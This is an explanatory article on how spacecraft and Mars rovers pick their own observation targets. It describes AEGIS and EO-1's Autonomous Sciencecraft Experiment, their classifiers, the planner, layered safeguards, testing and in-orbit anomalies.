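# Onboard science autonomy: how spacecraft and rovers choose their own observation targets

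## Why a distant spacecraft would choose its own target

Onboard science autonomy is software aboard a spacecraft that decides which observations to make, or which data to send back, without waiting for instructions from Earth. The main examples are the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which ran on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, and AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote for the Mars rovers Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance.

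On most missions, people choose the targets. The spacecraft sends data to Earth, scientists examine them and decide what to observe next, and commands go back before the next observation. Engineers call this cycle "ground in the loop". It works when the spacecraft has time to wait and the target will still be there when the commands arrive. A Mars rover usually doesn't have time to wait, and the eruptions and floods that a satellite watches for often don't last long enough.

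### One sol on Mars

A Martian solar day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours 40 minutes. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual routine. Controllers send commands once per sol, early in the sol, when Earth is in the sky at the landing site. This set of commands, the uplink plan, normally covers one sol and sometimes a few. If it includes a drive, the rover has to finish its work on human-chosen targets before it moves, because people picked those targets in images taken from its current position. After the drive, the rover photographs its new surroundings and sends the images to Earth (the downlink), where people use them to pick targets for the next uplink plan.

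Sol 780 of the Curiosity mission, in October 2014, shows how many hours are lost this way. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), a JPL study of how the rover's team spent its sols, uses a simplified version of that sol's plan as an example. The times below are in local Mars time, and the two uplink times come from that paper. The 15:00 relay pass is a round figure based on Spaceflight101's *MSL Science Planning & Operations*, which puts the pass that carries planning data in the mid-afternoon.

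| Local time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sol 780, 10:00 | The uplink window closes and the new plan takes over |
| Then | Engineering upkeep, followed by laser and camera work on targets that people chose in earlier images |
| Then | The drive, followed by images of the new place |
| About 15:00 | A relay pass sends those images towards Earth, in time for people to plan sol 781 |
| Evening to morning | Observations that need no chosen target, more relay passes, sleep |
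| Sol 781, 10:00 | The next uplink window closes, and work on targets at the new place can begin |

About seven of the nineteen hours from 15:00 to 10:00 have daylight, because Curiosity works near the equator, where the sun sets at roughly 18:00 and rises at roughly 06:00. The rover cannot use all seven because it sleeps to recharge its batteries and often has to warm the motors in its mast before moving them.

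Gaines and colleagues estimated the loss differently, from the rover's leftover electrical energy and the time its computer was awake but idle. They estimated that the rover had room for another 72 hours of scientific activity over the 19 sols from 780 to 798, a little under four hours per sol. This estimate includes spare capacity at any time of the sol, so it does not measure the post-drive gap, but it does show that the rover was not limited by a lack of energy.

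The rover can still do some useful work in the gap. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) lists wide panoramas, pictures of the sun and sky, and analyses in the onboard laboratory. But the team cannot pick out a particular rock after a drive because, as Raymond Francis of JPL explained in Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves*, "no one on Earth has seen where it [the rover] is yet".

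### Why the wait is so long

Distance accounts for little of the nineteen hours. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, so the round trip, images down and commands up, adds at most about 45 minutes.

Much of the rest comes from how the data travel. Curiosity's direct radio link to Earth is slow, and the team uses it mainly for commands, which are small. Nearly all the data go through orbiters that pass overhead three to five times in a typical sol. Gaines and colleagues use the term "decisional" for the last pass whose data reach Earth before the next planning shift begins. Anything people need to see for the next plan has to be recorded before that pass and fit within the volume of data that the passes up to that point can carry. Other pictures may still reach Earth, but too late to be used in that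 plan.

Planning takes time too. Scientists choose targets, engineers turn the choices into command sequences, and the team then simulates, checks and approves them. At the start of the mission this took 16 hours. By sol 780 the team had cut this to 10 hours, and some months later to 9.5. Finishing early would gain little, because the team normally can't send commands until Earth is back above the rover's horizon the next morning.

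The team's working hours can also delay new commands. For its first three months, Curiosity's team worked on Mars time, with shifts that started a few hours later every week and often ran through the night in California. Webster and Agle (2012), in *Curiosity team switches back to Earth time*, reported the planned return to more regular hours. Since then, the rover's afternoon has fallen at different times in the team's day. When the end-of-day data arrive late in the Earth day, the team waits until the next morning to start planning, so the rover starts its next day without a new plan.

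In *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) call the sols caught in this way "restricted" and put them at 41% of the mission. If the sol 780 drive had run into a restricted sol, the wait would have been forty-three hours instead of nineteen. The operations team also tends to keep the rover parked on a restricted sol, because driving away would make the images on their way to Earth useless for choosing targets.

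Smaller mismatches also reduce the time available for planning. NASA's *Sol 1672*, a post from Curiosity's mission log, mentions a "soliday", a day on which the team does no planning so that the two planets' schedules can realign. NASA's *Sols 1872-1875* describes a day when the data arrived about 45 minutes after planning had started, too late for the team to fully assess whether the rover was stable enough to move its arm.

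A mission could fix part of this without giving the rover any say in its targets. Members of the Curiosity team told Gaines and colleagues that they wanted a shorter planning process, more relay bandwidth and quicker relays. The planning process did get shorter. The relay fleet has lately been getting worse: NASA lost contact with the orbiter MAVEN in December 2025 and gave it up six months later, as CBS News reported in *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026). Three other orbiters still relay data for the rovers. Two of them are more than 20 years old, and one of the three was due to run out of fuel in 2026, according to Stahl (2026), in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*

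Even with perfect relays and a night shift, people on Earth would still have to receive a picture of the new place and spend some hours acting on it. Software on the rover can start as soon as the camera takes the picture.

### Why some instruments need a precise target

The effect of the gap depends on the instrument. Curiosity's navigation cameras have a field of view of about 45 degrees, which covers a strip about 2.5 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres. If such a camera points a few degrees off, the picture still shows most of the intended scene, so nobody needs to choose a particular rock first.

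ChemCam, the laser instrument on Curiosity's mast, has to be aimed much more precisely. It uses laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy (LIBS), in which a laser pulse turns a spot of rock into plasma, a hot glowing gas whose light shows which elements the rock contains. ChemCam works on rocks up to 7 metres away, but the spot it measures is usually less than a millimetre across. The team normally fires at a row or grid of spots, called a raster, which still covers very little rock. The telescopic camera that records where the laser struck sees a circle only about 6 centimetres wide at 3 metres.

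Aiming that finely is hard even when a person chooses the target. JPL gives the typical uncertainty in the mast's pointing as about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at a distance of 3 metres. Curiosity's scientists are interested in pale mineral veins because they record the chemistry of ancient water, but these veins are often less than 5 millimetres wide, so a laser aimed at the middle of one can miss it. The laser's telescope also has to focus on the rock. On SuperCam, the successor instrument on Perseverance, the autofocus needs a reasonable estimate of the distance before it can start its search, and stereo images supply that estimate.

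Blind targeting is a simple way to use a LIBS instrument after a drive. Before any person or software has seen the scene, the team sets a direction, such as a certain angle to the right of the rover and down towards the ground, and the laser fires at whatever is there. Blind shots return real chemical data, but JPL notes that they frequently miss the materials the scientists would have preferred. In many places they tend to hit the soil between the rocks. Software that picks targets is worth the trouble only if it does better than this, so blind targeting is a fairer comparison than an idle instrument.

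### Events that do not wait

Light time is hardly a problem for a satellite in low Earth orbit, because its signals reach the ground in milliseconds. People can also work out weeks ahead what it will pass over, so it doesn't face an entirely new scene the way a rover does after a drive.

Mission planners cannot predict what will be happening on the ground when a satellite passes over. A volcano may erupt, a river may flood or lake ice may break up at a time they did not plan for. If the satellite happens to photograph the start of an eruption, people learn of it only after the image has reached the ground and a person or program has examined it. By then the satellite may have missed its best chance for a second look, or be busy with observations that people requested days earlier. A rock on Mars would still be there later, but the eruption may have died down.

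The other difficulty is that an imaging instrument can record more data than the radio can send during the short periods when a ground station is in view, so every useless image sent takes the place of a useful one. If a satellite sends down a detailed picture of unbroken cloud, for example, people on the ground find out that it is useless only after it has used part of the downlink. Software that can recognise cloud on board can delete the image first and free the space. Earth Observing-1 carried software that searched new images for events and could change the satellite's schedule in response.

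Far from Earth, a spacecraft faces both kinds of delay. In *Robotic Space Exploration Agents*, Chien and Wagstaff (2017) give the example of a short-lived plume at a comet millions of miles away. A spacecraft that makes its own decisions could capture such an observation, which they call "otherwise impossible." A rover that misses a rock in the afternoon usually loses a sol, but a spacecraft that misses a plume may never get another chance to observe it.

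### Choosing a target is not choosing a path

Choosing what to observe is easily confused with other decisions that rovers make for themselves. Francis and Estlin use the term "science autonomy" for decisions about which measurements to make and which data to transmit, and they distinguish it from autonomy in navigation. When a rover navigates itself, people set the goal and the rover finds a safe way towards it. Landing software like that used to steer Perseverance to safe ground in 2021 does a related job in far less time.

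When software chooses a path or a landing spot, the outcome soon shows whether the choice was safe. A poor choice of scientific target is harder to detect, because a target's value depends on what the scientists want to know. If the software picks a dull rock and ignores a remarkable one beside it, the laser still fires, the spectrum is still good, and the software reports no error. Judging the choice takes someone who can look at the same scene and say what they would have picked.

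### What limits the choice

Onboard software makes these choices inside limits that people have set, and three of those limits matter for every system of this kind.

People on the ground set the criteria for a good target beforehand. Perseverance's default settings, for example, favour light-toned outcrop, which is bedrock still in place and usually paler than the loose material around it. Scientists can change the settings with each uplink plan. Between uplinks, the software ranks targets by its current settings, so under the defaults it will rank a dark boulder low even if the boulder is of great interest.

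The action set is everything the software is able and permitted to do with its decision. AEGIS may point an instrument on the rover's mast at the rock it has selected and start a measurement with settings people have already chosen. It does not drive the rover closer or use its arm. It rejects any target that would point the telescope too near the sun or put part of the rover in the laser's path. A bad choice of rock therefore wastes little more than some time and energy.

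People then review the data that come back. Francis and Estlin report that ChemCam results from an AEGIS target sometimes reach Earth in time to help choose the next sol's targets, and that the team has often followed up interesting chemistry found this way. Reviewers can also notice things that nobody had written a criterion for. In 2015, before AEGIS was installed on Curiosity, the team noticed unexpectedly high silica and hydrogen in readings from places the rover had already left, and drove it back to investigate. But people can review the data only after the laser has fired, and they have only what the rover recorded and sent.

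## How Earth Observing-1 detected events and rescheduled itself

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in November 2000 to try out new instruments for imaging land from orbit. The satellite met its goals in about a year, and NASA kept it flying. Starting in 2003, a team from JPL and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used it to test the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment's (ASE) event-detecting software.

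JPL had planned to fly the software on TechSat-21, a radar mission. After that mission was cancelled, the team adapted the software for EO-1. According to Chien, Sherwood and colleagues in *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent*, the planning and command software stayed much the same, but the team had to change the targets and image analysis to suit a very different instrument.

### The satellite and its computers

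EO-1 orbited at an altitude of 705 km, passing near the poles and repeating its ground track every 16 days. It could also point east or west of that track. In *Observing Volcanic Eruptions with Earth-Observing 1*, Davies (2015) counts ten chances to image a mid-latitude volcano in each cycle, half of them at night, with more chances closer to the poles.

All of ASE's onboard decisions depended on one instrument, an imaging spectrometer named Hyperion. For every 30-metre square of ground, Hyperion measured brightness in 220 narrow wavelength bands, from visible light (0.4 micrometres) into the infrared (2.5 micrometres). Each image was a strip about 7.7 km wide and several times as long. EO-1 also had a camera that covered a wider area, the Advanced Land Imager, but ASE could not access its data on board.

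The satellite had two identical processors, each capable of about 8 million instructions per second. One controlled the spacecraft, and the other ran the solid-state recorder that stored the images. ASE ran on the recorder's processor, where it could use about half the computing power and 128 of the 256 megabytes of memory. A desktop computer of the time was several hundred times faster than ASE's share. ASE therefore needed image tests that took very little arithmetic per pixel and a planner that needed little memory.

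### One turn of the loop

Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, explain ASE with the example of watching a volcano:

1. Scientists send up a list of places to watch, and the software schedules images of them.
2. Hyperion takes an image. All 220 bands go into the recorder.
3. The software copies part of the image into working memory: about 30 km of the strip, in 12 bands only.
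4. A classifier, which is a program that labels pixels, marks each one as hot or not hot.
5. The software compares the result with a trigger that people on the ground have set.
6. If the result meets the trigger, the software passes a new goal to the onboard planner, CASPER. The goal is usually another image of the same place.
7. CASPER adds the goal to the schedule and repairs any conflict that this causes.
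8. A program named SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) turns the scheduled activities into commands and sends them to the satellite's flight software.
9. Hyperion takes the new image, and the software can analyse that one too.

The team could choose any 12 bands, but had to choose them before the spacecraft took the image. According to NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, six were always for cloud detection and the other six varied with the classifier.

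The readings were also rougher than the ones scientists normally use. In *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft*, Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues (2006) explain that the software could subtract a dark image taken a few minutes before or after the real one, but skipped other corrections that ground computers make, so some infrared values were too high. The classifiers only had to detect events, though, and scientists could make careful measurements later with the full data.

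Detection and rescheduling were slow. Image analysis had the lowest priority of all the tasks on the processor, and CASPER took about eight minutes to plan a single observation. But the satellite usually had to wait hours or days for another pass over the same place, so a few minutes of computing made little difference.

### How the thermal classifier finds hot pixels

Lava glows in the infrared, in most cases more strongly towards the longer end of Hyperion's range, while reflected sunlight gets weaker in that direction. The thermal classifier uses this difference. According to Davies, Chien and colleagues, in *Maximizing Mission Science Return Through Use of Spacecraft Autonomy*, it examines four wavelengths: 1.25, 1.65, 2.25 and 2.28 micrometres. These are Hyperion's bands 110, 150, 210 and 213.

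Davies, the experiment's lead scientist at JPL, reproduces the classifier's decision chart. The chart has two labels for hot pixels, HOT and EXTREME, and a pixel gets a label only if it passes every test for that label. The numbers in the chart are radiances, which measure how much light reaches the instrument in each band.

| What the test checks | HOT | EXTREME |
|---|---|---|
| The pixel is bright enough | Bands 150, 210 and 213 are above 0.625 | Bands 110, 150 and 213 are above 12.5 |
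| Noise has not saturated the pixel | The same three bands are below 750 | The same three bands are below 750 |
| The spectrum has the right shape | Slope G is above 0.013558 | Band 213 is more than half of band 150 |
| A spike in band 213 is not the cause | The average of bands 150 and 213 is less than 1.2 times band 210 | The same |

Davies gives the threshold for G but does not give its formula. G is used to reject pixels whose radiance does not rise steeply enough towards longer wavelengths. This test is looser for the EXTREME label because the glow of a very hot source shifts towards shorter wavelengths, which flattens the rise.

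For example, an invented pixel from a night image might have radiances of 8 in band 150, 19.5 in band 210 and 20 in band 213. All three lie between 0.625 and 750, so the pixel passes the two brightness tests. Its radiance more than doubles between 1.65 and 2.28 micrometres, which we assume is steep enough for G. The average of 8 and 20 is 14, which is less than 1.2 times 19.5, or 23.4, so the pixel also passes the spike test. The software labels it HOT. It can't be EXTREME because its radiance in band 150 is below 12.5.

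Suppose bands 150 and 210 both read 1 and band 213 still reads 20, perhaps because of a faulty reading. The pixel is still bright enough, and its spectrum still rises. But the average of bands 150 and 213 is 10.5, above the limit of 1.2, so the software rejects the pixel.

After labelling the pixels, the software counts the hot ones. According to NASA JPL, the classifier has separate versions for day and night, and the software compares the count with one from an earlier image to check for new activity. An active volcano typically accounts for 5 to 30 pixels in an onboard image of 256 by 1,024 pixels.

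A HOT label means only that the pixel is hot, and a forest fire can also produce one. The software treats the heat as volcanic because scientists chose a volcano as the target. The classifier can also miss an eruption that exposes little hot rock. Hyperion is sensitive to heat from pixels with a brightness temperature above about 450 kelvin (177 °C), so the classifier will not detect a volcano that is warming up but still well below that temperature.

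### Clouds, floods and ice

MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote the cloud classifier, which compares brightness in six bands with fixed thresholds. The software can discard an image that is more than half cloud and schedule another try. If a daytime image of a volcano shows no heat, the software can also run the classifier to check whether cloud might be the reason.

That second check is not available at night, because the cloud test described by Griffin, Hsu and colleagues (2005) uses only reflected sunlight. The thermal classifier, however, works best in the dark. At night, the software might therefore fail to distinguish an erupting volcano under thick cloud from a quiet one. It was allowed to discard night images in which it detected no heat, so people might have no image left to check for the mistake.

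The University of Arizona's flood classifier uses ratios between bands to separate water from land, including water full of sediment. It then compares the amounts of water and land with those in a baseline image. If the water has spread, the software can request images of the neighbouring areas on later orbits to find the edge of the flood. The team used it to follow a rare monsoon flood on the Diamantina River in Australia. In ground tests, cloud or heavy smoke could make it fail.

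Arizona State University developed the classifier for snow, water, ice and land. Its main uses were to detect lakes freezing or thawing and sea ice forming or breaking up. For a lake, the software can track the fraction of ice and water pixels that are ice.

EO-1's software detected changes by comparing totals and proportions between images, which works even when the images don't line up exactly. It could not overlay two images on board and look for differences, because a one-second error in the timing of an image moved it about 7 km along the ground, or 230 pixels.

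Castano and colleagues give the trigger for sea-ice break-up as an example. It has two conditions:

- Cloud and unclassified pixels make up less than 60% of the image.
- Snow and ice make up less than 86% of all the snow, ice and water pixels.

Suppose that an image is 30% cloud, 20% land, 40% snow or ice and 10% open water. The cloud condition holds. Snow and ice make up 80% of the area that is neither cloud nor land (40 of the remaining 50 percentage points), so the second condition also holds and the software reports a break-up. The formula does not use earlier images. It works because scientists apply it to places where they expect ice and want to know when open water appears.

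### Rules written by hand and rules learned from examples

Scientists wrote most of the classifiers by hand. They studied Hyperion images, looked for bands that separated one kind of surface from another, and chose thresholds. They built the thermal, cloud and flood classifiers this way, as well as the original snow and ice classifier. For the snow and ice classifier, an expert started from 175 sample pixels, tried out rules, looked for mistakes and added rules to fix them. The final version had twenty steps.

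Castano and colleagues wanted to know whether a computer could learn the job from labelled images instead. An expert labelled 100 images, and the team used 50 for training and 50 for testing. They tried three learning methods:

- A search through all 11,175 possible ratios between pairs of usable bands, to find the best ratio and threshold for each surface.
- A decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no tests.
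- A support vector machine (SVM), which learns boundaries between groups of examples.

The team sent only the SVM to EO-1, alongside the hand-written classifier. They used a simpler, linear version because a full SVM may have to compare each new pixel with thousands of training pixels, which would have been too slow on the satellite's processor. For each of the five classes (cloud, ice, land, snow and water), the linear version multiplies the pixel's values in 11 bands by 11 learned weights and adds up the results. It then compares the five scores to choose a label.

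The two classifiers did about equally well. The hand-written one labelled 82.9% of the test pixels correctly, and the SVM 81.3%. If unclassified pixels count as water, the SVM is slightly ahead, with 83.8% against 83.0%. The learned classifiers took about a tenth as much of the expert's time as the hand-written one.

Both classifiers recognised ice poorly, but this barely affected those overall figures because ice made up only 2% of the test pixels. Each found about half of the ice. When the SVM labelled a pixel as ice, it was right only 40% of the time, compared with 53% for the hand-written rules. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors in the test were correct detections of small ponds that the expert had not labelled.

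Confusing ice with snow does not affect the break-up trigger, because the formula adds the two together. Missing water is more serious. The SVM found only 66% of the water pixels, partly because water is dark and often gave unusable readings. A scene that is 82% ice and 18% open water, for example, should fire the trigger. But if the SVM finds all the ice and misses a third of the water, the share of ice appears to be about 87%, and the trigger does not fire. Such errors would make the software overlook small openings in the ice.

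It did work on larger ones. On 1 December 2004 the SVM detected open water near South Georgia, an island in the far south Atlantic, and EO-1 took another image two days later. This was the first time the learned classifier had caused the satellite to act.

### How CASPER repairs a plan

When a classifier triggers a request for another image, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) fits it into the satellite's schedule. CASPER keeps a schedule of activities such as turning the satellite, taking an image or sending data to a ground station. It also predicts how each activity will affect the satellite's resources and state, including its power, free storage and the direction it is facing.

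The constraints are rules that the schedule must obey. For example, the activities under way at any moment must not need more power than the satellite has. If a new activity breaks a rule, CASPER has a conflict to resolve. It uses a method known as iterative repair:

1. Find the conflicts in the current plan and pick one.
2. List changes that might remove it, such as moving, adding or deleting an activity.
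3. Choose a change with the help of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking a promising option.
4. Make the change and check the plan again.
5. Repeat until there are no conflicts left.

If two overlapping observations together need too much power, CASPER can delete one. It may also be able to move one, although the satellite can only image a target while passing over it. Any change can cause a new conflict elsewhere, so CASPER has to check the plan after each one.

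Earth Observing-1's recorder held about nine scenes, and the satellite could normally take only one or two per orbit, as Rabideau, Chien and colleagues report in *Mission Operations with Autonomy*. Adding an image could therefore mean scheduling an extra downlink to free storage or dropping an image already in the plan.

Before ASE, the EO-1 team prioritized images by considering who had requested them, whether the requester had paid, and whether the images would show a short-lived event. Under ASE, people still ranked the targets at the start of each week, but the onboard classifiers could change the ranking after a detection. If a high-priority repeat image did not fit alongside a routine one, CASPER could drop the routine one.

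CASPER did not have enough memory to hold a detailed plan for a whole week. A typical week had about 100 observations, which broke down into some 7,800 activities. Planning them all in detail would have taken about 224 megabytes of memory, and CASPER had 32. It therefore planned only about six hours ahead in detail and kept the rest of the week in outline. The team also fixed some timings that a more flexible planner could have adjusted. This saved computing time and made CASPER respond faster, but Chien and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes made the plans worse.

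CASPER also relied on ground computers to calculate when EO-1 would pass over each target of interest and how the satellite should point. These computers sent up a table of the opportunities. The details of a possible follow-up image, which the team called the response scene, also had to be on board before the classifier ran. CASPER could decide to use an opportunity in the table, but it could not schedule an image of a place the table did not include.

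### From plan to commands

CASPER works with activities such as "take an image of this volcano". SCL breaks each activity into individual satellite commands, using scripts that people wrote on the ground. To take one image, the satellite has to set the speed of its reaction wheels (the wheels that turn it), swing towards the target, record the data and turn back towards the Earth below.

Before sending a command, SCL checked whether the satellite was ready for it. For example, a command might require the instrument to be in a certain mode or the battery to have enough charge. This was one of several overlapping safeguards, which included the flight software's own checks.

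An instrument sometimes recorded for a few seconds longer than planned and used more storage than CASPER had predicted. CASPER then replaced its prediction with the actual figure so that it would not schedule later images that the recorder had no room for.

### What the software could do with a result

After analysing an image, ASE had four kinds of action available:

- Take another image. This could be the same place at the next opportunity or, during a flood, the area next to it. If the first image showed nothing of interest, the software could go to another target on the list.
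- Send the full data, with all 220 bands and the whole strip.
- Send a summary. This could be a small picture of the classifier's results, the number of hot pixels, or the readings from the hot pixels in a few useful bands.
- Discard the image.

The software could combine these actions, for example by sending a summary immediately, keeping the full image for a later downlink and scheduling a second observation.

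The summary made the quick alerts possible because it was small enough to travel with the satellite's routine engineering data, which was sent at ground contacts about every three hours. It was limited to about 20 kilobytes, the most the operations team could promise to send at every contact. A full Hyperion dataset could be larger than 500 megabytes and had to wait for a high-speed radio link. On the ground, the result could also alert other instruments through a network called the Volcano Sensor Web.

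### Mount Erebus, 7 May 2004

Davies and colleagues chose Mount Erebus in Antarctica for the first volcano test because the lava lake at its summit was a steady source of heat that a working classifier should detect. The first detection was on 7 May 2004, according to SatNews (2009).

Hyperion took an image of the volcano, and the thermal classifier found the lava lake. CASPER then scheduled another image for the next opportunity and removed a routine observation of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy, to make room. Davies and colleagues don't say which constraint made the two observations conflict.

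Meanwhile, the software made a small picture of the classifier's results and sent it to Earth with the number of hot pixels. Scientists received these results two hours after the first image was taken. Five hours later, EO-1 took the second image, without needing anyone on the ground to approve the change of plan. The second image also showed heat from Erebus.

Under the old procedure, the second image would have taken much longer. According to Rabideau and colleagues, scientists often waited several days for a ground station to deliver the image data on tape. If they then wanted another image, they requested it at the next weekly planning meeting. Late changes were possible but difficult, and the team usually thought they weren't worth the risk once the commands were on board.

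When NASA announced the result, SpaceNews quoted Steve Chien, the JPL technologist in charge of the software, who called it "a giant leap toward a thinking spacecraft". Chien also said the software could capture short-lived events that would otherwise be missed. The Erebus observation showed that every step worked in orbit, from recognising heat to taking another image. It did not test Chien's claim about short-lived events directly, because the lava lake would still have been there a week later.

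The seven-hour follow-up also depended on Erebus being in Antarctica. EO-1's tracks were closer together near the poles, so the satellite could observe a volcano there again much sooner than one at middle latitudes, where it had ten chances in 16 days, or about one every 38 hours. The software could react just as quickly over Italy, but the satellite would usually have taken longer to return.

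## How Earth Observing-1's autonomy was limited and tested, and what it returned

The ASE software could turn the satellite and open its instrument covers without approval from the ground. The mission had cost more than $100 million, and EO-1 was in contact with the ground only five to eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. The team therefore put several layers of checks between the software's decisions and the hardware, and switched the software on one part at a time.

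### The checks between a decision and the hardware

Every request for an image, whether from a classifier or from people on the ground, first had to satisfy the rules in CASPER's model of the satellite. For example, Hyperion could not stay on for more than 19 minutes because it would overheat. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes how the team found these rules. The team read EO-1's operating documents, had CASPER plan observations that the satellite had already made, and compared CASPER's commands with the ones people had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, the model might be missing a rule.

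SCL then used the satellite's latest readings to run its own check before sending each command. Afterwards it checked that the command had arrived and, after a delay, that it had produced the expected effect.

EO-1's flight software was the next safeguard. It treated commands from SCL like commands from the ground and rejected any that would endanger the satellite. If the satellite was already in danger, the flight software could put it into a safe state until people had worked out what was wrong. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this protection was "not foolproof", so the team did not want to rely on it.

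All of ASE's commands passed through a program called the Flight Software Bridge. Operators could also tell the bridge to block those commands or to shut down some or all of ASE, but they had to wait for a ground contact to do so. ASE ran on the recorder's processor, so an ASE crash would not directly stop the computer that controlled the satellite. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, the planning system never controlled the burns that changed EO-1's orbit.

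One of the hazards the team worked through was sunlight reaching the instruments. The covers were normally open only while the instruments pointed at the Earth. If the satellite turned with the covers open, the instruments could end up facing the sun. Chien and colleagues list a safeguard at each level:

| Level | Safeguard against sunlight |
|---|---|
| Operations staff | Check which way the satellite will face whenever the covers are open |
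| CASPER | Schedule turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Refuse to start a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Put the satellite into a safe state if the covers are open and it is pointing near the sun |

These layers were not completely independent. The team used a program to generate some of SCL's checks from CASPER's model, so a mistake in the model could also appear in the checks. For some commands that needed precise timing, readings from the satellite reached SCL too slowly, so the team left out several checks. NASA JPL acknowledges that SCL then sent those commands much as an ordinary prepared sequence would, without the extra protection.

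### Testing on the ground

Engineers can test an ordinary command sequence by running it, because they know beforehand what it will do. ASE could produce a huge number of sequences, depending on the satellite's condition and what people had asked for. The team described each test with 38 parameters, such as whether the covers were closed and how long an image would take. Even with only two values for each parameter, there would be 2³⁸ combinations, or about 270 billion.

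The team instead started from a normal week of operations and varied it. They chose five values for each parameter: a normal one, two at the edges of the acceptable range, and two extremes. Changing one parameter at a time gave about 150 tests. Changing every pair would have taken 17,575 tests, so the team planned to use a method that cut that number to fewer than 100. They also generated random tests, mostly close to normal conditions, and had the simulator change the satellite's condition during tests.

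The main test period lasted two months. Most of it went to examining results and repeating earlier tests, which left time for about 2,400 two-hour runs. NASA JPL does not give the number completed. Chien and colleagues report that each new version of the software typically had to pass about 100 full-system tests on workstations, and that finding and fixing problems could take several hundred runs.

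Workstations were fast and plentiful, but they could not reproduce the timing of the satellite's computers. Three test computers had the same type of processor as EO-1 and ran its flight software, but they lacked real instruments, a data recorder and a radio transceiver. The team had to simulate these parts, and some of the simulations were wrong.

### Switching the software on in orbit

The team began with parts of ASE that could do little harm, and let it choose a target only after it had successfully taken and sent images:

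| Date | What the team tested in orbit |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The cloud classifier |
| May 2003 | SCL |
| July and August 2003 | Plans that software had prepared on the ground |
| October 2003 | CASPER opening and closing Hyperion's covers, making a calibration measurement and sending data down |
| November 2003 | CASPER's first attempt to take an image, which ended when the recorder's processor restarted |
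| January 2004 | CASPER taking and sending five images |
| March 2004 | Onboard analysis of one image changing the next target |
| May 2004 | The last of the 20 validation experiments |

For these early tests, the team uploaded ASE a few days in advance. After each test, they restarted the recorder's processor with its original software. ASE became EO-1's main operations system in November 2004 and began running around the clock in January 2005.

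The 20 experiments consisted of five successes at each of four tasks: taking an image, sending it to Earth, keeping or discarding an image after analysis, and choosing the next target after analysis. One run could count towards two tasks, so the 20 successes came from 11 runs. Failed attempts did not count. On 25 March 2004, for example, cloud covered the lake that the software was supposed to check for ice, and the target-choosing part of the test failed.

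In the cloud-filtering test, the team replaced the command to delete an image with a dummy command, so the image still reached Earth and people could check whether the software would have been right to discard it. But the test formally required only that the software act on its classifier's result, so the five successes are weak evidence of how often the classifier was right.

### What went wrong

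By July 2005, ASE had been involved in about 25 anomalies over more than 22 months. Many were minor, but four caused the mission to lose images. NASA JPL reports that errors in the model of the satellite were the most common type, and that problems increased after new versions of the software.

The restart in November 2003 happened while Hyperion was taking an image. The recorder's processor was supposed to run a routine memory task at least every eight seconds, and would restart itself if the task was late. ASE's tasks appear to have kept the memory task from running. When the processor restarted, the satellite's main computer switched the recorder off, which wiped ASE's code and logs. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on the ground, so they traced it by reading the code. They changed the flight software so that a late memory task no longer forced a restart.

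In July 2004, one of SCL's safety rules prevented a downlink. The rule required the radio transceiver's voltage and current to be at the right levels before SCL could switch it on, but those readings were meaningless until the transceiver was on. Nobody had noticed the problem on the ground because the simulator always gave the readings of a transceiver that was already on. SCL had also blocked the recorder from being cleared because the planned downlink had not finished, so the images were still there when operators started the downlink manually.

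A more serious error came in February 2005. While trying to separate two overlapping observations, CASPER left the satellite in a state it could not correct. That state conflicted with every later observation in the schedule, so CASPER kept deleting them, and the mission lost 11 images. Operators noticed the problem when the expected images did not arrive. The team stopped ASE to find the cause, then changed the scheduling software to prevent the error from happening again.

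Two overlapping observations caused trouble again on 19 June 2005, this time with the covers. CASPER sent SCL the activity that opened them without the one that closed them. CASPER began deleting later observations but left in an activity to turn the satellite back towards the Earth. SCL checked the covers before the turn, found them open, and closed them before turning the satellite. SCL's safeguard against sunlight worked after CASPER's had failed, and the satellite returned to a normal state without help from the ground.

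None of the cases in the report damaged EO-1, but some checks stopped useful work unnecessarily. On 1 April 2004, a timing bug made SCL treat the preparation of an image for analysis as failed, although it had succeeded. SCL blocked the first classifier and CASPER removed the second from the schedule, so a usable image was not analysed.

### What the figures measure

The counts in the table below come from JPL's project page. The data and cost figures come from JPL's validation report, and the alert time comes from JPL's 2017 news release, *How A.I. Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake*.

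| Result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Images taken | 67,104 | Count over the mission |
| Images that came from the sensor web | 5,971 | Count over the mission |
| Onboard science scenarios run | 1,470 | Count over the mission |
| Scenarios with a positive trigger | 257 | Count over the mission |
| Data in volcano, ice and flood images | 97,350 MB acquired, 837 MB returned | Team's totals up to 2005 |
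| Time to notify researchers of an event | Typically within 90 minutes | Team's summary |
| Yearly operating cost | From $3.6 million to $1.6 million | Mission budget |
| Part of the yearly saving due to ASE | About $1 million | Mission manager's estimate |
| Value of ASE over five years | $113 million | Team's projection |

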